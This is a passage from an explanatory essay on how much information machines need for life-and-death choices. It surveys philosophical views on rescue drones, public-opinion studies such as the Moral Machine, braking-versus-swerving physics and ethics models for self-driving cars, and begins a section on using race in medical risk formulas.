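If the odds are unrelated to age, the drone could usefully learn either fact, or both, depending on what it is meant to maximise:

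| What the drone learns | Expected lives, if it maximises lives | Expected life-years, if it maximises life-years |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 16.25 |
| Survival odds | 0.6 | 19.5 |
| Ages | 0.5 | 25 |
| Both | 0.6 | 25 |

Once a drone that maximises life-years knows the ages, learning the odds doesn't change its choice, because even a 0.4 chance of 50 years is better than a 0.6 chance of 15. The odds could change its choice only if the older person's chance were more than 3.3 times the younger's. Over a thousand rescues in which both drones know the ages and odds, this drone would gain about 5,500 more years of life than one that maximises lives saved, but about a hundred more people would die.

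### Maximising benefit

Utilitarians hold that the right action is the one that produces the most well-being. Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021) apply this view to self-driving cars in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*. A utilitarian would save the greater number and would generally prefer the young to the old, because the young have more years left to enjoy, but would ignore sex, which doesn't reliably predict a person's future well-being. It is less clear how a utilitarian should treat disability. Disabled people often report high satisfaction with their lives, although many people assume that disability makes life much worse, and doctors are poor at predicting how they would feel if disabled. Two utilitarians with the same utility function could therefore disagree about whether a disability is worth observing.

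An argument from self-interest supports a similar conclusion. Contractualists in the tradition of John Rawls ask what you would choose if you did not know which of the people you were. Suppose you were equally likely to be either of the drone's two patients. Your chance of surviving would be 0.3 under any policy, but you could expect 15 years of life if the drone favours the younger one and 9.75 if it tosses a coin. Savulescu and colleagues think it plausible that contractualists would save the younger person for this reason.

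Lin (2016), in *Why Ethics Matters for Autonomous Cars*, describes a car that must hit either an eight-year-old girl or an 80-year-old grandmother. The girl has her whole life ahead of her, and the grandmother might insist that the car spare the girl. The obvious objection to sparing the girl for her age is that it is discrimination. The professional code of the engineers' association IEEE commits its members not to discriminate by age, and Lin points out that a reason to discriminate isn't necessarily a legitimate one. He is also uneasy about choosing at random, because the car would then choose between lives without deliberation when there may be reasons to prefer one.

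### Equal claims and lotteries

The philosopher John Taurek argued in 1977 that the number of people saved does not matter in itself. If you can save either five strangers or one, none of the six stands to lose more than his or her own life. Taurek said he would toss a coin, because he thought giving everyone an equal chance best expresses equal concern for each person. Interpreters disagree about whether he thought the toss was required or only permissible.

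For a drone that follows Taurek, the two people's ages have no value, but their survival odds can. *Saving People and Flipping Coins* (Ben Bradley, 2009) attributes to Taurek an "Equal Greatest Chance" principle, on which everyone should get the same chance of survival and that chance should be as large as possible. With odds of 0.6 and 0.4, a fair coin gives the two people survival chances of 0.30 and 0.20. To equalise them, the drone has to favour the person with worse odds, flying to that person 60% of the time, which gives each a chance of 0.24.

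The drone would also have been better off by its own standard if it hadn't learned the odds. Before it knows whose odds are better, a fair coin gives each person a 0.25 chance as far as the drone can tell. Free information has made things worse, as it did for the cautious agents who departed from expected utility. The same remedy works here, since a drone that commits in advance to a fair toss can learn the odds without harm.

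The economist Peter Diamond raised a related problem in 1967 for John Harsanyi, who had argued that society should maximise a weighted sum of individuals' expected utilities. Segal's *Randomization and fairness axioms and objections* illustrates the problem with one kidney and two patients, each of whom would get a utility of 1 with the kidney and 0 without it. Giving the kidney to either patient yields a total utility of 1, and tossing a coin yields the same expected total. The toss is therefore no better under Harsanyi's theory, but Diamond thought it plainly was better. The problem is general, because a lottery's expected utility is an average of the utilities of its outcomes and can't exceed the best of them.

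One way round this is to treat having had a fair chance as part of the outcome. Suppose it is worth f life-years that both people had an equal chance. In the original case, where both have survival odds of 0.6, an uninformed drone tosses a coin and achieves 19.5 + f. A drone that knows the ages can either save the younger person for 30 or toss a coin for 19.5 + f. Therefore:

Value of learning the ages = max(10.5 − f, 0)

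If f is at least 10.5, the drone should toss the coin even when it knows the ages, and learning them is worth nothing.

Much of the philosophical dispute is about the size of f. In *Kamm on fairness* (1998), Broome holds that a coin toss is the only fair way to choose between saving five people and saving one, but that you should save the five because the greater good overrides fairness. That makes f positive but limited. In *Against Fair Chances*, Nir Eyal denies that fairness applies directly to how chances are distributed, which would make f zero. Taurek would probably reject the formula, since it adds up benefits to different people.

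Critics also call defenders of equal chances inconsistent. Once the coin has landed, the loser's chance is gone, so it seems that the drone should restore equality by tossing again, and then again. Fleurbaey's *Assessing risky social situations* reports a 1992 reply by Larry Epstein and Uzi Segal that a single toss is enough, because the drone should assess people's chances at one relevant time and remember what it has already done.

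### Goods too small to decide between lives

The philosopher Frances Kamm takes a position between the maximisers and Taurek. In her best-known case, you can save one person's life, or save another person's life and also cure a sore throat. A maximiser would choose the second option. Kamm thinks you should toss a coin, because a sore throat is an "irrelevant good" when lives are at stake. But Kamm (1998), in *Are There Irrelevant Utilities?*, also distinguishes goods that go to the people whose lives are at stake from goods that go to others, and argues that the extra good from helping one side should sometimes count.

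It's hard to say where the line falls, but Bourguignon and Mossé propose a test in *How to Count Sore Throats*. When two people have equal claims to rescue, fairness gives each a 50% chance, and letting a further benefit decide takes that chance away from one of them. The benefit must therefore be important enough to weigh against a 50% chance of life. Preventing sore throats isn't important enough, however many there are, but saving someone from paralysis in one leg might be. Kamm thinks preventing such a paralysis can break a tie between two deaths, although no number of them could outweigh a death.

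The test becomes less clear as the number of people grows. If the drone could reach only one of a thousand people, a fair lottery would give each a one-in-a-thousand chance. Perhaps a chance that small is easier to outweigh, so a sore throat could decide whom the drone reaches. But a fair chance of life may remain important however small it is, and letting the sore throat decide would then deprive a thousand people, rather than one, of something important. Bourguignon and Mossé leave both possibilities open.

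For the drone, much depends on the size of the difference in remaining years. If the two people had 41 and 40 years left, learning which was which would be worth 0.3 life-years to a maximiser. A follower of Kamm could reasonably treat one extra year as irrelevant and toss a coin, but thirty-five extra years is too many to treat that way. Savulescu and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants chose which of two infants to save. People favoured the infant who would live much longer, but tended to prefer a coin toss when the life expectancies were as close as 40 and 41 years. Only two of 109 participants would toss a coin between saving one life and saving five.

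The older person could still object. USC Gould's *Questions for Frances Kamm* (2006), a list prepared for a law and philosophy workshop, quotes Kamm's requirement that we be able to show the people passed over that "the additional good is worth depriving them of an equal chance at life". The list then describes someone who would survive with paraplegia and is passed over for someone who would survive without it. He could reply that he would gladly accept paraplegia to live, so the other person's better health is no reason to let him die. A 70-year-old could say the same about having only 15 years left. Kamm (2023), in *Allocation of Scarce Resources, Disability, and Parity*, connects irrelevant goods with the idea, which a maximiser has to reject, that moral equals are not substitutes for one another even when saving one would produce more value.

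### Deciding as if one already knew

Even if an equal chance matters, an argument in *Decide as You Would with Full Information!* (Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve, 2012) makes it harder to defend keeping the drone ignorant to provide one. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve imagine two ten-year-olds, Adam and Bill, who will go blind unless a stranger called Teresa treats them. One medicine would leave both with a considerable visual impairment, at a utility of 0.8 each. The other would leave one child with perfect sight, at a utility of 1, and the other with a severe impairment, at 0.65. Each child is equally likely to be the one with perfect sight.

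The riskier medicine gives each child an expected utility of 0.825. Ex ante Pareto, a widely accepted principle, requires choosing an option that has higher expected utility for every person before the uncertainty is resolved. Under this principle, Teresa must choose the riskier medicine. But suppose she counts the utility of whichever child ends up worse off more than 4/3 times as heavily as the other's. She would then choose the safe medicine if she knew the unlucky child would be Adam, and also if she knew it would be Bill. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve conclude that she should choose the safe medicine now, because she already knows what she would do with full information. The vehicle at the crossing brakes without a heat reading for the same reason.

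Someone who follows ex ante Pareto would give the risky medicine before knowing which child would lose, and switch to the safe one after finding out, whichever child it was. Finding out would therefore lower each child's expected utility from 0.825 to 0.8, so by that standard Teresa should avoid it. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve think the standard is wrong, because a guardian acting for one child would approve of the risky medicine only because he doesn't know what it will do. If both children's guardians knew, one would object.

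A defender of ex ante Pareto can answer that people's own judgments about risk deserve respect, especially if they are adults who know as much as Teresa does. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve doubt that autonomy requires deferring to poorly informed preferences, or to preferences about a medicine that belongs to someone else. They concede more when the decision-maker acts as a person's agent. In 2009 a US task force advised against routine mammograms for women in their forties because it judged that, for each woman, the expected harms slightly exceeded the expected benefits. A doctor may owe each patient advice based on her own expected harms and benefits. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve think public officials must also consider the women who end up worst off because nobody found their cancer in time.

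The other reply comes from ex ante fairness, the view that equal chances matter in themselves and not only as a safeguard against favouritism. On this view, a child who ends up with a severe impairment after an equal chance of perfect sight has suffered less unfairness than one who never had that chance. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve don't say whether this is correct, but they show that their principle can accommodate it as long as Teresa includes the chances when she describes the outcomes, as the f in the drone's formula does. She then asks whether it is better for both children to have a considerable impairment, or for one to see perfectly and the other to have a severe impairment after a fair chance of perfect sight. Her answer is the same whichever child is unlucky, so she can still decide as she would with full information.

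The principle doesn't determine where a drone that maximises life-years should fly, because the best choice depends on which person is younger. But it is relevant to whether designers should withhold people's ages from the drone. In a related case, Teresa could easily find out which child a medicine would harm. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve say that if she didn't bother, she could not justify the result to that child by pointing to her ignorance. Similarly, if remaining years ought to count, designers who withhold the ages need a better justification to give the 30-year-old than the drone's lack of information. If each person should instead get an equal chance, a drone that has the ages can still choose at random.

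Ignorance may not even give people an equal chance. In *Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle*, Anna Mahtani points out that a person's prospects depend on how we describe that person. In her example, a doctor has one dose of medicine and gives it to whichever of two patients arrives first. The doctor doesn't know whether that is Alice or Belinda, so each has a 50% chance, but "the first to arrive" is certain to get the dose. Similarly, a drone that always flies to the person on its left may assign equal chances to "the 30-year-old" and "the 70-year-old", while the person on the right has no chance. A coin toss removes that inequality, but Mahtani would say it creates another, because once the coin has landed out of sight, "the person the coin favours" is certain to win. She argues that choosing one set of descriptions as correct is itself a moral choice.

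### What the public prefers

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza et al., 2018), the largest study of the question, collected 39.6 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories. Visitors to a website saw pictures of a self-driving car about to crash and chose whether they preferred the outcome if it stayed on course or if it swerved. Each session contained 13 such accidents. The website varied nine factors: species, number of lives, age, sex, fitness, social status, whether pedestrians were crossing legally, whether the victims were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the car had to swerve. Because several factors varied at once, the researchers used a statistical method called conjoint analysis to estimate how much each one affected who was spared.

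The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The probability of being spared was 0.49 higher for young characters than for old ones. If exactly one of the two groups survives, that corresponds to choosing the young about three times in four. Neither figure is an exchange rate between young and old lives, so a designer couldn't copy it into a utility function. Respondents had weaker preferences for sparing women, fit people and people of high status. The countries fell into three broad clusters. The preference for the young was much weaker in the "Eastern" cluster, which includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and stronger in the "Southern" cluster, which includes Latin America.

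Savulescu and colleagues note that the participants chose to take part and that many were men in their twenties and thirties, though answers differed little between demographic groups. The more serious criticism is that the choices on offer gave participants no way to say that the car should ignore age or sex, which Germany's ethics commission had recommended the year before.

In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) added the option to treat people equally. They randomly split 2,352 people in the United States and Britain into two groups. When one group had to choose between saving men and saving women, 87.7% chose women, much as the Moral Machine's visitors had. The other group could also choose to treat the lives of men and women equally, and 97.9% did so. In a further study, 89.9% of participants preferred allowing a car on the road that considered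 only features of the situation, such as the number of people at risk, to allowing one that also considered who those people were.

In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Awad and colleagues objected to Bigman and Gray's wording because the options for favouring one group mentioned killing and the option for treating people equally didn't. They suggested that fewer people would choose the equal option if it said the car should "indiscriminately kill" children and elderly people. Bigman and Gray had anticipated part of this objection and run a second study, in which the equal option said the car would decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still chose that option for sex, fitness and status, but Awad and colleagues found that support for it had dropped by 16 to 27 percentage points on half the questions.

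Awad and colleagues also had unpublished data from sliders that visitors could set for each factor after judging the 13 accidents, with equal treatment at the midpoint. Among 585,531 users, the most common setting for sex, fitness and social status was equal treatment, although the same users had favoured high-status characters when judging the accidents. The preference for the young remained strong. Each slider started at an estimate of the user's preference based on those judgements, which may have discouraged some users from moving it to the middle. But for each factor, the results were similar among users who had moved that slider.

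The two sides therefore agree about most personal features and disagree mainly about age. In *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025) examine what "equal" treatment means and propose replacing equality with impartiality, which requires only that personal features have no influence on the decision. A car could meet this requirement by tossing a coin, by alternating between the two groups, or by staying on course and hitting whoever is in the way, so impartiality alone does not determine what the car should do. Staying on course is impartial but not equal, because it gives the person in the car's path no chance of being spared.

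They asked 102 people about dilemmas in which the impartial option was one of these three rules. Staying on course was the most popular, chosen 76% of the time, compared with 67% for random choice and 61% for alternation. Taurek's coin, then, was not the favourite even among impartial rules. Support for impartiality also fell as the option became more specific, and it fell much further for age than for sex:

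| Impartial option offered | Chose it for sex | Chose it for age |
|---|---|---|
| "Treat equally" (Bigman and Gray) | 97.9% | 77.3% |
| Decide whom to kill without considering personal features (Bigman and Gray) | 92.6% | 61.1% |
| Stay on course, alternate or choose at random (Paulo and colleagues) | 89.5% | 41.2% |

The samples differ, and the last is small, so wording may not explain the whole decline. Still, a designer could find majority support for either ignoring age or considering it, depending on how the question is asked. Answers about sex barely depend on how the question is asked, as long as people have an impartial option.

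Even a stable majority wouldn't settle what a machine should do, since majorities have often held views that we now regard as prejudice. Savulescu and colleagues propose that policymakers first screen survey results for bias and then check which preferences fit with serious moral theories. Utilitarians, contractualists and Kantians would all reject a preference for saving women, so it fails this test. A preference for saving more lives passes, because only strict egalitarians such as Taurek oppose it. They tentatively suggest that large differences in remaining years of life should count and small ones should not. A drone built on that advice would need only a rough estimate of age in most rescues.

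## What would a self-driving car need to know in an unavoidable crash?

The rescue drone could fly to either patient equally well, so only facts about the patients could decide between them. But when a car is about to crash, some manoeuvres are much more dangerous than others, whoever is in the way. *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem* (Davnall, 2019) argues that, for this reason, a car that can't avoid hitting something should brake as hard as possible in a straight line, whoever is in front of it or at the roadside. The trolley problem is a philosophers' puzzle in which someone can divert a runaway tram away from several people and towards one.

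Davnall's argument covers a well-maintained car that will hit something whether or not it swerves, with no other vehicle involved. If the car could stop in time there would be no dilemma, so the obstacle must be within its stopping distance, and any swerve that misses it must be sharp. Philosophers' examples rarely mention braking, as though the brakes had failed. Davnall replies that brake failures are rare and usually predictable, and that a self-driving car could require a service long before a failure became likely.

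### One budget of grip

Most of the danger comes from the car's speed. Davnall cites research by Erik Rosén and Ulrich Sander, who found that a pedestrian hit at 50 km/h is more than twice as likely to die as one hit at 40 km/h, and more than five times as likely as one hit at 30 km/h.

Only the tyres can slow the car or turn it. A rolling tyre grips the road better than a sliding one, but it can transmit only a limited force before it starts to slide. Davnall compares this limit to a budget that braking and steering share. A car that swerves must therefore brake less than it could, or it will skid.

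Davnall describes the two forces as simply adding up. In fact they act at right angles, so they combine like the short sides of a right-angled triangle:

(braking)² + (steering)² ≤ (total grip)²

A car that uses 60% of its grip to steer therefore has 80% available for braking. Suppose it is travelling at 60 km/h on a dry road, with enough grip to slow by 8 metres per second every second, when someone appears 13 metres ahead. If it brakes in a straight line, it hits that person at about 30 km/h. If it steers with 60% of its grip and brakes with 80%, it moves about 2.2 metres sideways over the same distance, enough to miss the person ahead, but hits anyone standing in its new path at about 41 km/h. Rosén and Sander's figures imply that this bystander would be roughly two and a half times as likely to die as the person ahead would have been.

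That calculation assumes the swerve goes as planned. If the tyres slide, the car may spin and hit something side-on, without the protection that designers build into the front. The bonnet slopes to lift a pedestrian out of the way, and the crumple zone absorbs energy that would otherwise reach the passengers. Davnall quotes figures from D. C. Richards showing that, in collisions with a speed change of 30 mph, 3% of drivers die in frontal impacts and 25% die when another vehicle strikes the side of theirs. For a speed change of 40 mph, the figures are 17% and 85%.

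A swerving car is also harder for other people to predict. Children who have run into the road may leap back towards the pavement just as the car turns that way. Bends are a partial exception, because a car that brakes in a straight line on a bend may leave its lane. Davnall thinks this problem is modest, because cars should take tight bends slowly, which leaves more grip for steering.

### How much a fact about the victims would have to matter

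Since swerving is more dangerous, a fact about the victims can change the best action only if it outweighs the extra danger. Suppose the person 13 metres ahead is 30 with 50 years left to live, and the bystander is 70 with 15 years left, the same remaining years as the drone's patients. Let r be the probability that an impact at 30 km/h kills. Braking then loses an expected 50r years of life. A perfectly controlled swerve loses an expected 2.5 × 15r, or 37.5r, so a car that maximises life-years should swerve.

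But swerving loses its advantage if the 70-year-old is a third more likely to die from the same impact, because the two losses are then equal. A skid could also send the car into both people at the higher speed. If the probability of this is s, it adds 125rs to the loss from swerving, so braking is better whenever s is above one in ten. Davnall gives no estimate of how often a swerve would end in a skid, so the physics does not establish the claim that braking is *always* least risky. It does show that a car which counts only lives should never swerve to hit one person instead of another.

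The case for swerving is stronger when more people are ahead of the car. If ten people are ahead and one is at the roadside, the expected loss is 10r lives from braking and 2.5r from a controlled swerve. Swerving remains better as long as the chance of a skid that hits everyone is below 30%. Davnall argues that the car can't count people reliably, while admitting that it is tempting to think some number of them must justify a swerve.

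### What the car cannot find out

A car's sensors scan a crowd from the side, so the people in front hide those behind. If three more people are standing behind the bystander, the swerve that seemed to save lives has the same expected loss as braking, even with no risk of a skid. The car also can't detect how fragile people are. Ordinary clothing hides differences in build, and swerving away from several athletic young adults could do more harm if the car hits one frail person instead.

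Other facts in philosophers' examples have no reliable outward sign. In one scenario that Davnall discusses, three drunk pedestrians stumble into the road, but illness or disability can also cause staggering and slurred speech. Visitors to the Moral Machine preferred to spare executives over criminals, but clothing doesn't reliably identify either.

The car could look up such facts in government databases or read them from devices that pedestrians carry. A crash takes only seconds, so every car would have to collect this information about everyone nearby all the time. Davnall objects that this would be a massive breach of privacy and a security risk, and that richer pedestrians would probably find ways to fake their data. The observation therefore isn't free in Good's sense, because even if it improved the choice in a rare crash, people would face the loss of privacy and the security risk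 on every ordinary journey.

Data about the road raises fewer privacy concerns. A car with data on kerb height, the state of the verge and the grip of each stretch of road could judge a swerve much better, but somebody would have to update the map whenever a pothole formed. Better sensors and maps could reduce these engineering problems, but better recognition software would not reveal a person whom no sensor can detect.

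*The folly of trolleys* (Roff, 2018) lists four general limits on what a car can observe: the range of its sensors, their fidelity, objects that block the view, and latency, the time the car takes to process a reading. At 60 km/h, a car with a latency of a tenth of a second travels 1.7 metres before it can act on a reading.

### When steering is the better choice

Davnall also claims that a car should never prefer swerving in a single-vehicle emergency, even if the road beside the obstacle might be clear. Arab, Khaleghi and Aslansefat (2026) provide evidence against this in *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles*. They simulated a car on a dry road approaching a truck that blocks a junction but leaves a gap beside it, using 1,165 combinations of speed and time to collision. Steering strategies avoided the crash in 81% of cases, compared with 45% for braking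 alone, and cut the mean impact speed from 18.9 km/h to about 9 km/h.

The advantage depended on conditions that a car would have to measure. When the collision was 0.7 seconds away or less, steering succeeded in about a quarter of cases. With one second's warning, the car could not avoid the collision at any speed tested if the friction coefficient was below 0.3, as on ice. In a few tests with a narrow gap, steering to avoid the truck always failed, while braking worked half the time. The simulations also assume that the car correctly detects the truck and the edges of the road, which is one of the things Davnall doubts.

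Arab and colleagues also found that a crash was unavoidable but could be made less severe in only 1.9% of the combinations. In another 18%, nothing the car could do would have helped. A car at this junction would therefore almost never have had a choice between two crashes. The junction's geometry explains this pattern, so other roads may differ.

*Dodging the Moose* (2026), which reports experiments with a real vehicle, describes a planner that calculates how far the car could move sideways in a given time at its current speed and relates that distance to the width of the danger zone. This calculation needs no information about who or what is in the zone.

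Davnall is less confident when other vehicles are involved. If an oncoming truck leaves its lane, even a stationary car may be hit very hard, so mounting the kerb could be safer. Whether it is depends on the distance to the truck, the width of the road and who is on the pavement. Davnall still recommends braking in most such cases, because a slower car can turn more sharply and the truck's driver gets more room to correct.

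Braking can also cause a rear-end crash. In another of Davnall's examples, a loose tarpaulin lands in front of a car with a large truck close behind. The car should brake gently and hit the tarpaulin, but if a person were under it, gentle braking could be fatal. Davnall leans towards caution about whatever is ahead, because a manufacturer will install the same policy across a whole fleet, and some of those cars will mistake people for tarpaulins.

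*How to Brake?* (2025) studies a chain of three vehicles in which the first and third brake as hard as they can and the middle one learns how hard to brake. The study calculates harm from the vehicles' relative speeds and masses. When two vehicles collide and stick together, the lighter one changes speed more. If a 15-tonne truck hits a 1.5-tonne car from behind at a closing speed of 20 km/h, the car gains about 18 km/h, compared with 10 km/h if another 1.5-tonne car hits it. The mass of the vehicle behind can therefore change how hard the middle vehicle should brake.

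The car may also be able to choose which part of a vehicle takes the impact. In *SACA* (2025), a large language model chooses among braking and steering manoeuvres, some of which direct the impact towards the energy-absorbing front or rear and away from the cabin and battery.

### Systems that weigh people's claims

Some researchers want the car to consider who is at risk. Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2020) propose the Ethical Valence Theory in *Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*. It holds that everyone near the car has a claim not to be harmed, which is stronger if their likely injury is worse. Each person also has a "valence", a rank that reflects how strongly the public wants to protect people of that kind. In the paper's example ranking, young pedestrians come first, old pedestrians second, then young and old passengers, and other adults last.

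A "moral profile" is a rule for combining claims and valences. Under "risk-averse altruism", the car protects the person with the highest valence unless that puts its own passengers at severe risk. Under "threshold egoism", it protects its passengers unless that puts someone with a higher valence at severe risk. Severe risk begins at a speed change of about 25 km/h for a pedestrian and 28 km/h for people in a frontal collision.

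Evans and colleagues apply both profiles to a car that can hit a young pedestrian, a wall or another car:

| Initial speed | Risk-averse altruism | Threshold egoism |
|---|---|---|
| 54 km/h | hits the pedestrian | hits the wall |
| 27 km/h | hits the wall | hits the pedestrian |

At the higher speed, every option exceeds the limit for severe risk, so each profile switches to its fallback: the altruistic car protects its passengers and the egoistic car protects the pedestrian. At the lower speed, neither the passengers in a crash with the wall nor the pedestrian in a collision with the car would face severe risk, so the altruistic car protects the pedestrian and the egoistic car protects its passengers.

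Changing the speed reverses all these choices, but age matters less than the ranking suggests. Under the theory's rules, the altruistic car's choice at each speed would be the same if the pedestrian were an ordinary adult. At 54 km/h the car no longer uses the ranking. At 27 km/h hitting the wall also best protects the people in the other car, who would rank highest if the pedestrian were an adult.

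To apply the theory, a car needs to know everyone's position and speed, the masses of the vehicles, roughly how easily each person would be injured, and whatever features determine the ranking. In the example, the car knows every position perfectly, and most manoeuvres succeed with a probability of 0.8 at both 27 and 54 km/h. Davnall's physics implies that a sharp swerve is much more likely to fail at the higher speed. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that estimates of harm will be rough, since the car can't know, for example, how the occupants of another vehicle are sitting.

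In *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions*, Gros, Kester and colleagues (2025) estimate moral weights from people's choices. Their ethical goal function is a utility function with six moral attributes as inputs: physical harm, psychological harm, the victim's responsibility for the danger, how much of a normal lifespan the victim has had, whether the car's action is legal, and environmental harm. They asked 89 people on a Dutch university campus, mostly students, to choose between pairs of outcomes or have the car take no action.

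The resulting model works in two stages. If one outcome involves at most a minor injury and the other a severe injury or death, the car chooses the less harmful one. Otherwise, it adds up the weights for the six attributes and chooses the outcome with the higher total. On average, the model correctly predicted 63.8% of the choices the researchers had held back for testing. Since participants rarely chose inaction, a coin toss would have predicted about half.

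If everything else is equal, the weights for serious crashes would make the car kill someone rather than commit a minor traffic offence, such as briefly entering a bus lane, and severely injure someone. Severe injury has a weight of 0.45 and the offence has a weight of −1.71. Together they score −1.26, which is lower than the −0.70 for a death without an offence. The car would also kill someone who was fully responsible for the danger rather than severely injure someone who was blameless. Probably few participants would endorse either rule, and the estimates are imprecise. Gros and colleagues call the model a proof of concept and say that it needs testing in realistic simulations.

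A car could supply only some of the six inputs. It can determine whether its planned manoeuvre is legal and estimate physical and environmental damage. It may detect that a pedestrian is on a crossing, but it will often be unable to determine whether the person is distracted. No sensor can detect whether someone will develop post-traumatic stress disorder.

### Facts that predict what happens next

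Gros, Werkhoven and colleagues (2025), in *A methodology for ethical decision-making in automated vehicles*, point out that when people in the Moral Machine experiment spared children, they may have thought that children are more vulnerable and less able to get out of the way, or that everyone deserves a certain number of years of life. The experiment couldn't distinguish these reasons, but they would affect a car's decision differently. A child's vulnerability and ability to move away affect what happens after each manoeuvre, whereas a right to a certain number of years affects only how to value the result.

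One way to separate these roles is to give everyone equal weight in the utility function and check whether the observation can still change the best manoeuvre.

| Observation | Can it change the manoeuvre if everyone counts equally? |
|---|---|
| Speed, distance, grip, width of the gap | yes |
| Whether the object is a person | yes |
| Mass and distance of a vehicle behind | yes |
| Number of people in each path | yes, if the difference is large enough |
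| Being a child | yes, by predicting movement |
| Being old | yes, by predicting injury |
| Wearing a helmet | yes, by predicting injury |
| Drunkenness | only by predicting movement |
| Occupation or criminal record | no |

If a person is drunk, the car needs to detect their staggering, which its sensors can do. Whether alcohol or illness causes the staggering makes little difference to where the person will go next.

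An observation can pass this test and still be a bad input. Evans and colleagues discuss an example from Noah Goodall in which a car must hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom is wearing a helmet. Hitting the rider with the helmet would probably cause less harm in that crash. But if riders knew that cars did this, they would have a reason not to wear helmets, and more of them would die in other crashes. The policy would therefore change the situations cars later face. Hitting the rider without a helmet would avoid that incentive but would look like a punishment for breaking the law. Evans and colleagues suggest that it might be wise to leave helmets out of the decision.

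Knowing that a pedestrian is a child matters most before there is any emergency, because a child may be more likely to step into the road. Suppose a car is about to pass someone on the pavement. As in the earlier examples, hitting any person has a utility of −100. Slowing down has a utility of −0.05 and prevents a collision. If an adult steps out once in 10,000 times, the expected loss from not slowing down is 0.01, so the car should keep its speed. If a child steps out once in 1,000 times, the expected loss is 0.1, so the car should slow down. This is statistical discrimination, but it protects the child without giving the child's life extra weight.

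Once a child is in the road and the car is braking as hard as it can, recognising that the person is a child is much less useful for prediction. It might still help the car predict which way the child will run. Otherwise, it could change the manoeuvre only if the car were designed to treat age as morally relevant.

### Choices made before the emergency

Roff argues that the trolley problem misrepresents driving because the problem involves a single choice with known results. A car makes a long series of decisions, each based on an incomplete picture that it keeps updating. Engineers often model this as a "partially observed Markov decision process", in which the agent assigns probabilities to the possible states and chooses actions for their long-run results. In such a model, slowing down near a blind spot is as much a moral choice as swerving, and the car faces it far more often.

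*ReactBench-AD* (2026), a benchmark that inserts hazards into a driving model's path, shows that a little more warning can make a collision avoidable. With half a second of look-ahead, braking at up to 8 metres per second squared could not prevent the collision in 22% of cases in one dataset and 28% in another. At the benchmark's longer look-ahead times, every collision was avoidable.

A real crash raised the same issue in January 2026. NHTSA (2026), the US road-safety regulator, opened an investigation after a driverless Waymo car struck a child within two blocks of a school in Santa Monica, California. It was drop-off time, and other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby. According to KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*, Waymo said that the child had stepped out from behind an SUV and that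 the car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before impact. The company reported minor injuries.

EVMagz (2026) reports that the regulator is assessing whether the car was cautious enough before it saw the child, given the children, crossing guards and parked vehicles around it. A slightly lower speed could have made a large difference, because stopping distance grows with the square of speed. The braking that slowed the car from 17 mph to 6 mph would, over the same distance, have stopped a car travelling at about 16 mph. To choose a lower speed, the car needed to know only that children were likely to be near and that parked vehicles could hide them.

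*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to route planning in ordinary driving. It defines risk as the expected severity of a collision and calculates it separately from each road user's point of view. A car that overtakes through another driver's blind spot may detect that it has enough room, but the other driver has had no chance to anticipate the manoeuvre. The paper compares a car that minimised only its own risk with one that weighted everyone's risk equally, in 683 simulated scenarios at junctions, merges and on a highway. The second car accepted 7.5% to 8.7% more risk for itself and reduced the risk to other road users by 8.4% to 22.3%. A car that considered only other people's risk did worst overall, because it put itself in too much danger.

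The planner needs each road user's predicted position and speed, the uncertainty of those predictions, and the likely severity of a collision. It also needs an estimate of how well other people can predict what the car will do. Tolksdorf and colleagues set that estimate by hand because few models of it exist, and the other vehicles in their simulations did not react to the car. How much this kind of planning would help on real roads is therefore uncertain, but it does not require data on anyone's age, sex or occupation.

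## How much does knowing a patient's race improve medical decisions?

A car seldom needs data on anyone's race or sex, but medicine is a harder case because race often helps predict disease. American doctors have long used it in formulas that estimate a patient's risk of heart disease or cancer, and many of them now want to remove it. In *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity*, Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2025) estimated how much patients would lose if doctors did. They treated race, including Hispanic ethnicity, as an observation and calculated its value for three decisions: whether to recommend a statin to prevent heart attacks and strokes, whether to recommend drugs to prevent breast cancer, and whether to recommend a CT scan to look for lung cancer.

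### The point of indifference

The utility function gives a score of 0 to leaving a patient alone. Intervening has a cost c, which covers money, side effects and lost time, and brings a benefit of 1 if the patient has the disease or would develop it. For a patient whose risk is r, the expected utility of intervening is therefore

r(1 − c) − (1 − r)c = r − c

The doctor should intervene when r is greater than c, so the decision threshold t equals c, which Coots and colleagues call the "point of indifference". Existing guidelines imply a value for c, so they didn't have to measure it. American guidelines recommend statins for people whose ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease is above 7.5%. If that threshold is right, the costs and burdens of a statin are 7.5% as large as the benefit of giving one to somebody who would otherwise fall ill. The thresholds for the other two decisions are a five-year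 risk of 1.67% for breast cancer and 2% for lung cancer.

### Removing race from a formula

Coots and colleagues began with three attribute-aware formulas that doctors already use and derived an attribute-blind version of each. For lung cancer, they calculated every person's risk four times, as if the person were White, Black, Hispanic or Asian, and changed nothing else. They then averaged the four results, weighting each by the probability that someone with the same age, smoking history and other characteristics belongs to that group:

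P(disease | X) = Σᵣ P(disease | X, R = r) · P(R = r | X)

Here R is race, r is each possible value of it, and X is everything else in the formula. Suppose a smoker's risk is 3% if he is Black and 1.8% if he isn't, and 15% of smokers with the same X are Black. The blind estimate is 0.15 × 3% + 0.85 × 1.8%, or 1.98%. This is just under the threshold, so the blind formula recommends a scan for none of these smokers, while the aware formula recommends one for only those who are Black. As in Good's proof, the blind estimate is the weighted average of the aware estimates.

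### Large errors, small losses

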